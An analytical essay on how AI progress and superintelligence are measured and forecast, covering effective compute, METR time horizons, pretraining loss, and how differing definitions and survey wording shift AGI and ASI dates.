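Thorstad's five reasons count most strongly against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude. He accepts that falling research productivity may not greatly threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and a short explosion could still matter a great deal. In his bottleneck example, ten years of progress would happen in one. Chalmers had already argued that even if returns diminish, a modest gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed would have some of the same effects. Genewein and colleagues, who cite Thorstad, agree that such sustained growth is a strong assumption and that frictions usually turn it into an S-curve. They add that nobody knows at what point growth would start to slow in AI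 research.

Acceleration isn't ruled out by ideas getting harder to find either, because the number of researchers could grow too. Suppose that each time AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it will take three-quarters as long. Starting with a doubling that takes a year, ten doublings will take less than four years. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, it will take 1.5 times as long, and ten doublings will take 113 years. This calculation doesn't require a measure of intelligence, but it leaves out experiments, which need chips as well as researchers, so the real threshold for acceleration is probably stricter. METR's *Notes*, informal research updates from an organisation that tests AI models, include a 2026 discussion of a paper on whether such feedback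 would be strong enough to sustain itself.

Thorstad's fifth reason has the same weakness as the claims he attacks, because linear growth in chess ability, like exponential growth, can come from the choice of scale. A lead of 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, means a player can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. If a program gains 400 Elo points every ten years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against any fixed opponent grow tenfold each decade.

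Thorstad is more convincing when he asks people who talk about huge increases in intelligence to explain what they mean. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, and it is hard to say what that could mean. Thorstad also challenges his opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that grows exponentially, and says that nobody has. METR has since published one, although its tasks come mostly from software.

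### Computing power and its logarithm

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has claimed that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Resources can be measured in dollars or chip operations, but intelligence has no such unit, so nobody can test the claim without a separate way to measure it. If the measure is a score fitted to benchmark results, such as *C*, the claim means that every tenfold increase in resources adds about the same number of points. If the measure is e^*C*, the same results show intelligence growing as a power of resources, which is far faster than a logarithm.

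If the rule is taken as a definition, "twice as intelligent" has no meaning, because the ratio between two models' intelligence depends on the unit of money. In dollars, the base-10 logarithms of a million and a billion are 6 and 9, so a billion-dollar model would be 1.5 times as intelligent as a million-dollar one. In thousands of dollars, the logarithms are 3 and 6, so it would be twice as intelligent.

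Genewein and colleagues estimate that one such resource, *effective compute*, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten because each figure is uncertain.

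Researchers can count hardware and spending without testing a model. Their measure of algorithmic progress, however, depends on which result they hold fixed, such as the accuracy that the image-recognition program AlexNet reached in 2012, because a new method might save a lot of computing on one kind of task and none on another.

For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models using different combinations of the public methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the computing needed 12-fold, and better model designs and training methods reduced it 3.7-fold. If we can multiply these gains, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year, while Genewein and colleagues use threefold a year. Progress may be faster in large models, but the gap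 between these figures shows how much estimates of "effective compute" can depend on the test and the scale of the experiment.

A forecaster who wants to predict general ability from effective compute also needs to assume how ability responds to compute. Genewein and colleagues say that progress will be slow if steady gains in ability require exponential growth in compute, and exponential if ability grows in proportion to compute. They leave both possibilities open. The uncertainty is partly about the world and partly about which scale to use for ability.

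Some of their forecasts avoid the problem by predicting cost. They estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job will fall at least fourfold a year, even if spending on hardware stops growing. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. This estimate could be wrong, but its meaning is clear. Almost anyone could afford a job that only a government or a giant company can afford today, even if no model ever became cleverer.

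### METR's time horizon

METR measures how long the tasks are that a model can do. It times skilled people on each task, then has models attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the results, and a model's *time horizon* is the human working time at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers who developed the measure. That is how long the tasks take people, and the model may have finished them much faster.

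METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* reports that among models released since 2024, they doubled about every three and a half months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. "Doubled" has a definite meaning here because hours are a real unit. But the horizons are based on how long people take to do the tasks, so if METR had timed slower workers, every model would have had a longer horizon.

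The tasks come mainly from software engineering, so a forecaster who uses time horizons to predict general ability must assume that other kinds of work follow the same trend. Even within software, the tests can overstate the models' ability. METR reports in its notes that project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes that recent AI agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests in a well-known benchmark.

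A forecaster must also assume that hours are the right scale for ability. Suppose a task is a chain of steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 34 steps. Raising its reliability to 99 percent doubles that horizon to 69 steps. If ability were proportional to hours, each doubling would add as much ability as all previous progress combined, and at the recent rate a doubling takes three and a half months.

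The curve that METR fits uses the logarithm of the time horizon as the model's ability, like *C* in the table, and the horizon itself corresponds to e^*C*. Time horizons and effective compute have both been growing roughly tenfold a year. The same models' ability has therefore grown roughly in proportion to effective compute when measured in hours, but fits Altman's rule when measured by the logarithm of hours.

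A change in the *rate* of progress can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI used four measures to look for an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2, showed none, and a single straight line fitted it best. In that test, models have only five attempts to submit working code and no access to outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't concentrated on training models to work under these limits. If so, progress accelerated on some kinds of work but not others, and no single number could show that difference.

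### Pretraining loss

OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on tasks. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly they do this on text they haven't seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most AI methods use an intelligence that comes from training such a predictor on a vast amount of data. He wants AI companies to base shared safety standards on the measure.

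Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so comparing two models by perplexity is equivalent to comparing them by loss, as Raschka explains. Loss and perplexity are a real example of *C* and e^*C*. If loss fell in a straight line, perplexity would fall exponentially.

OpenAI published figures for 13 models, measured on code from its own projects. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next piece of code rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 47 percent for the third model.

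In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (METR, 2026), Cotra and Denain calculated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The acceleration isn't just an effect of the logarithmic scale, since perplexity also fell between six and seven times as fast. But the loss measures how well the models predict OpenAI's code, so this doesn't mean that their intelligence is growing seven times as fast.

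It may not even mean that research has become seven times as productive. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fast decline comes from OpenAI catching up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the bend is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small.

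Using loss to measure general ability assumes that better prediction makes a model better at everything else. This is broadly true of models that share the same later stages of training, but much of the recent progress has come from those stages. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously.

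The reverse has happened in 2026, with a sharp bend in loss but no matching bend in Epoch's capability index. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use a long output to work through a problem, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could become much better at predicting the next word without an equal gain on tasks that require thousands of words of reasoning.

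Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because their models divide text into different pieces and learn from different data. And we can't tell from a model's loss what it can do. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70, but people found out what a model with a loss of 0.76 could do only by building one.

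These gaps matter for Pachocki's main proposal, that companies agree not to go below certain levels of loss until they can better understand and monitor their models. Companies could respond by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit by comparing open-weight reasoning models whose base models were equally good at prediction. Their scores on Epoch's index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit on loss would cut the speed of progress by about half at most.

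## How the definition of superintelligence changes its forecast date

Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can still give very different dates for superintelligence if one uses a much more demanding definition. How much the definition matters depends on whether AI's abilities improve together.

Suppose superintelligence means surpassing people in ten domains, and machines have a 90 percent chance of surpassing us in each one by a certain year. If the domains are independent, the chance that machines surpass us in all ten by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If machines can only surpass us in all ten or in none, the chance is 90 percent.

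Now suppose the definition requires only eight of the ten domains. If the domains are independent, the chance of meeting it is 93 percent (35 percent for all ten, 39 percent for exactly nine and 19 percent for exactly eight). If they move together, the chance is still 90 percent.

Progress in one domain could also set another back, for example if a company had to split a fixed budget between them. In the extreme case, machines always fall short in exactly one domain, which is equally likely to be any of the ten. They still have a 90 percent chance of surpassing us in each domain, but they never surpass us in all ten and always surpass us in at least eight.

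| How the domains are related | Chance of all ten | Chance of at least eight |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 35% | 93% |
| Moving together | 90% | 90% |
| Exactly one always behind | 0% | 100% |

Suppose a forecaster thinks the date when machines surpass humans in each of ten domains is normally distributed around 2040, with a standard deviation of six years. If the domains are independent, there is an even chance that machines surpass humans in at least one by 2031, in at least eight by 2044 and in all ten by 2049. If machines surpass humans in every domain at the same time, all three dates are 2040. In the independent case, two forecasters who agree about every domain could therefore give dates for superintelligence 18 years apart, if one defines it as surpassing humans in at least one domain and the other as surpassing them in all ten.

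The strong general factor in AI benchmark scores doesn't show that machines will surpass us in every domain at once, because it describes only how models compare with one another. Even if machines improved at the same rate in every domain, they would surpass us later in the domains where they started further behind. The chance that they surpass us in every domain by a given year also can't exceed the chance for the hardest domain, however closely the domains are linked. If machines have a 30 percent chance of surpassing us at judging research by that year, they have at most a 30 percent chance of surpassing us at everything.

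### How high to set the bar

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains of interest" is closer to eight domains than to all ten, but he doesn't say how many exceptions he would allow. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind define ASI more specifically, as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts on virtually all tasks, even if the experts had ten years to work on a single problem. It would also be perhaps ten times faster, so it would have to beat the result of 20,000 experts working for ten years, or 200,000 person-years of work, within about a year.

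The imaginary experts have only the technology of 2010. Without that limit, they could in principle meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer.

Nobody can hold this contest, but there are a few rough substitutes in history. Mathematicians worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, from 2010 to 2020 and didn't solve it. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents proved that the equations can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. But the agents could draw on research published after 2010, and tens of thousands of mathematicians never worked on the problem together. This is also only one task, while the definition covers virtually all tasks.

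Genewein and colleagues count a collective of millions of copies as one system, which could bring the date forward. If a problem splits into independent parts, 200,000 copies of an AI that merely matched a human expert could do all of the experts' work in a year. For such problems, the date of ASI would depend mostly on the cost of running the copies. Where each step depends on the one before, extra copies would help much less, and the AI would have to be faster or better than an expert.

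They also consider a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs about equally well with and without help from a large group of people. This definition could be much harder to meet, because people might still improve a system's results long after it had surpassed them. They set the definition aside partly because its name is misleading. Even if people had no cognitive work left to add, someone would still have to decide which results were useful and worthwhile.

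The stricter definition is easier to test, at least for one kind of task at a time. Researchers can run the same system with and without human help and compare the results. By this standard, people are not yet obsolete in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), a report on how its staff use AI, found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

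### Tasks, occupations and 69 years

The clearest evidence that wording changes forecast dates comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey asked some of them when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", which it called *high-level machine intelligence*. Their combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast gave that a 50 percent chance by 2116, 69 years later.

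An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. For both questions, respondents were also told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone would adopt it. Yet the gap between the two forecasts was more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions got different answers. Some people may have imagined physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have thought about adoption despite the instructions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

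That last request may matter a lot. Machines can do every occupation only once they can do the hardest one, so a person who has just thought of a very hard one will probably give a later date. Someone who reads "every task" may instead picture AI improving in general and forget about the hardest tasks. This would explain the direction of the gap, but it would hardly explain its size.

The format of the question also affected the forecast dates. Half of the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success. The others received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and gave a probability for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50 percent date was 2040 (17 years away) with the first method and 2057 (34 years away) with the second.

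The survey is now mostly of historical interest. The researchers surveyed expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as those with a Millennium Prize, and it took three. That forecast was odd even in 2023, because it was three years later than the forecast for AI doing every task. The gap is small, and different people answered the two questions, but a consistent group wouldn't expect AI to do every task before it could do one of them. The researchers most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last that machines would take over.

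### The newest forecasts

More recent forecasts mostly give earlier dates, but they define their targets in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that the median forecast for AGI on the prediction site Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The report adds that Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. People who write questions for a prediction site have to specify exactly what will settle them, which narrows the target and usually makes it easier to reach.

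The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more demanding definition. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article on whether AGI predictions can be graded, reports that LEAP counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top 10 percent of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast, made in spring 2026, was 2050. In a survey described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task was 2030.

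Some of the most recent forecasts give even earlier dates. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, published in October, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article in Defense One, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

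| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | AI beats top experts on 90% of non-physical tasks | 2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Metaculus, early 2026 | A system meets the site's own criteria for AGI | 2033 |
| AI Futures Project survey | AI is better than people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
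| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI researchers are worth more than the best human ones | Probably 2027 |

Definitions can't explain all of these differences. LEAP requires success on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, while the AI Futures Project survey requires it on every cognitive task, which sounds harder. Yet LEAP's date is 20 years later. LEAP's cost limit and its comparison with top experts may explain part of the gap, but the two groups probably also disagree about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI is about definitions, but that people who share a definition and the same information still disagree a great deal.

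Surveys can also define the same term differently. For Grace and colleagues, "high-level machine intelligence" does every task better and more cheaply than people. In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant a machine that could do most professions at least as well as a typical person. Sarma and colleagues warn readers about such confusions, but at one point use Müller and Bostrom's wording to describe Grace's results.

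They also separate three events that people often treat as one: an AI with some ability exists, businesses use it widely, and it measurably changes the economy. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. AI should spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, but user counts don't measure how far businesses have reorganised their work around it.

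Wording can have even larger effects on estimates of small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey in which the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5 percent. When people had to answer in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Nobody has reported an effect of this size for AGI dates, but this result is a good reason to check how a question was worded before interpreting the answers.

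### Forecasting an event instead

Some forecasters predict something that people could observe and avoid the word "intelligence". OpenAI has two such targets. The first, set for September 2026, was an automated "research intern", which OpenAI defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced that month that it had reached this goal. The second, set for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that would work under human supervision to advance both AI and AI safety research.

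These targets are clearer than "superintelligence", but people can still disagree about whether they've been met. OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't include a success rate or a limit on how much direction it may need. In October, a month after OpenAI announced its intern, the company's agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Someone who expected an intern to finish most one-day jobs alone would say OpenAI hadn't reached the goal. The March 2028 date is also a company's target, and companies set targets partly to motivate staff and investors.

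Lifland and colleagues define the arrival of their Superhuman AI Researcher as roughly the point when an AI company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. This definition doesn't require a list of research skills or any weights, because the company's preference already reflects how much each skill matters. But no company will ever face that choice, so people can only ask what a company would do.

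OpenAI has asked its staff a milder version of this question. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount to have the best agents for three months. That suggests the agents are already very valuable. It doesn't mean they are 40 percent of the way to replacing everyone, because the rest of the team would still be there to direct them, and the last few people may be much harder to do without than the first.

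Lifland's group moved its forecast earlier because of evidence about the speed of research. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's estimate deserves some caution because it measured progress on clearly defined tasks and had no control group. Progress on vaguer research problems might not have sped up as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in Lifland's group, had previously given a Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

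Sarma and colleagues suggest events that should make planners reconsider long timelines, such as AI systems substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Anthropic weights each task by how long it would take a human, so two weeks of routine coding count for far more than an hour spent choosing the right experiment. With different weights, the share for the same work could be well below 50 percent or above it.

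### Is AI research one ability?

One forecast would be enough to date an automated AI researcher if AI research were a single ability, but if it is a bundle of separate abilities, the date depends on the slowest of them, as in the ten-domain example. OpenAI's second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), provides some evidence on which is the case.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents completed without human intervention 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished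 models.

The gap of 54 percentage points between monitoring and serving code could reflect two abilities, or one ability if serving code is simply harder. If both kinds of work follow the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses for its index, with the same slope, an improvement that raised serving code from 25 to 79 percent would also raise monitoring from 79 to about 98 percent. If monitoring stayed at 79 percent instead, that would be evidence against a single ability.

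We can apply this test to the tasks of different lengths. On the same curve, an improvement that raised the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks from 23 to 46 percent should have raised the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13 to 30 percent. It actually rose to 35 percent, which is fairly close, so one ability could account for most of the difference between short and long tasks. The result is rough because, as OpenAI warns, its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. If they learned to avoid tasks the agents couldn't do, the success rate would rise even if the agents stayed the same.

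Task length is also a poor guide to the kind of work involved, and the evidence on kinds of work points towards separate abilities. OpenAI's first report divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. This doesn't prove that they plan badly, since a good plan can be much shorter than a mediocre program. But the researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

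*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reports that frontier agents still find such research difficult, though its findings are tentative and the researchers want to test more cases and newer models. They acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate on superintelligence, and say they recruited collaborators who didn't all share it. GPT-6.2 Astra's poor choices between research proposals also suggest that agents find this kind of research difficult.

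The boundary between what humans and AI contribute to research ideas may be moving. According to The Rundown AI, the people OpenAI interviewed said humans came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their lead in ideas.

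For now, an AI agent's chance of completing a project that needs several kinds of work is limited by the kind it does worst. At its current success rates, an agent that had to both monitor a training run and write the serving code would succeed at both at most 25 percent of the time, or about 20 percent if the two outcomes were independent. If a person wrote the code, the agent would succeed at the monitoring 79 percent of the time. AI could therefore speed up research a great deal long before it could do all of it, so the two events need separate forecasts.

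### Can anyone test a vague forecast?

The *State of AI Report* is unusual in grading its own predictions. According to Lee, it counted two of the previous year's ten predictions as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and it grades a prediction with several conditions on every condition. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so it isn't clear how anyone will grade it.

People already disagree about whether AGI is here. According to Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), OpenAI suggests that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks we got AGI "when we started to have language", because language models could do things nobody had trained them to do, and he and Peter Norvig announced its arrival in 2023. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who popularised the term, thinks today's systems still don't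 qualify, because a truly intelligent one wouldn't need to read the entire internet. At the end of 2027, Agüera y Arcas could judge the prediction late and Bach could judge it wrong, even if they agreed on what the machines could do.

We can learn which forecasters to trust only if their predictions could be proved wrong, which is a serious problem for claims about superintelligence that lack a date or a definition. Concrete predictions can be checked. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median LEAP expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one set of the test's questions. The questions change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the experts were clearly too cautious.

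Concrete forecasts may not bear on the question people care about. The AI Futures Project found that forecasters' combined predictions for 2025 were about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention. But Epoch AI reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. Eli Lifland, whose dates are early, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for waits of several decades, disagree mainly about what high benchmark scores will lead to, so scoring their benchmark predictions won't settle their disagreement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that measurement is also getting harder.

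We can forecast the consequences of AI progress without defining superintelligence. In a pilot study, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts and ten "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of prediction) to suppose that AI matches top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They then asked how likely it was that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. People who disagree about whether such a system would be superintelligent can still answer, and their answers show where they disagree on substance.

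Governments can use forecasts like this more easily than a date for AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system could be dangerous in cybersecurity or biology without being generally intelligent, and several AI companies already tie their safety rules to specific dangerous abilities. An official who has to protect a power grid needs to know when AI will be able to attack it, whether or not that AI counts as generally intelligent.

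Forecasting AI's consequences has two drawbacks. First, a forecast can fail for reasons that have little to do with AI's abilities. For example, a prediction that AI will replace most accountants by 2035 could fail because a law requires human signatures. Second, some consequences arrive too late to serve as a warning. A wave of AI cyberattacks would clearly resolve a forecast, but an official preparing for such attacks would prefer an earlier signal, even a vaguer one.
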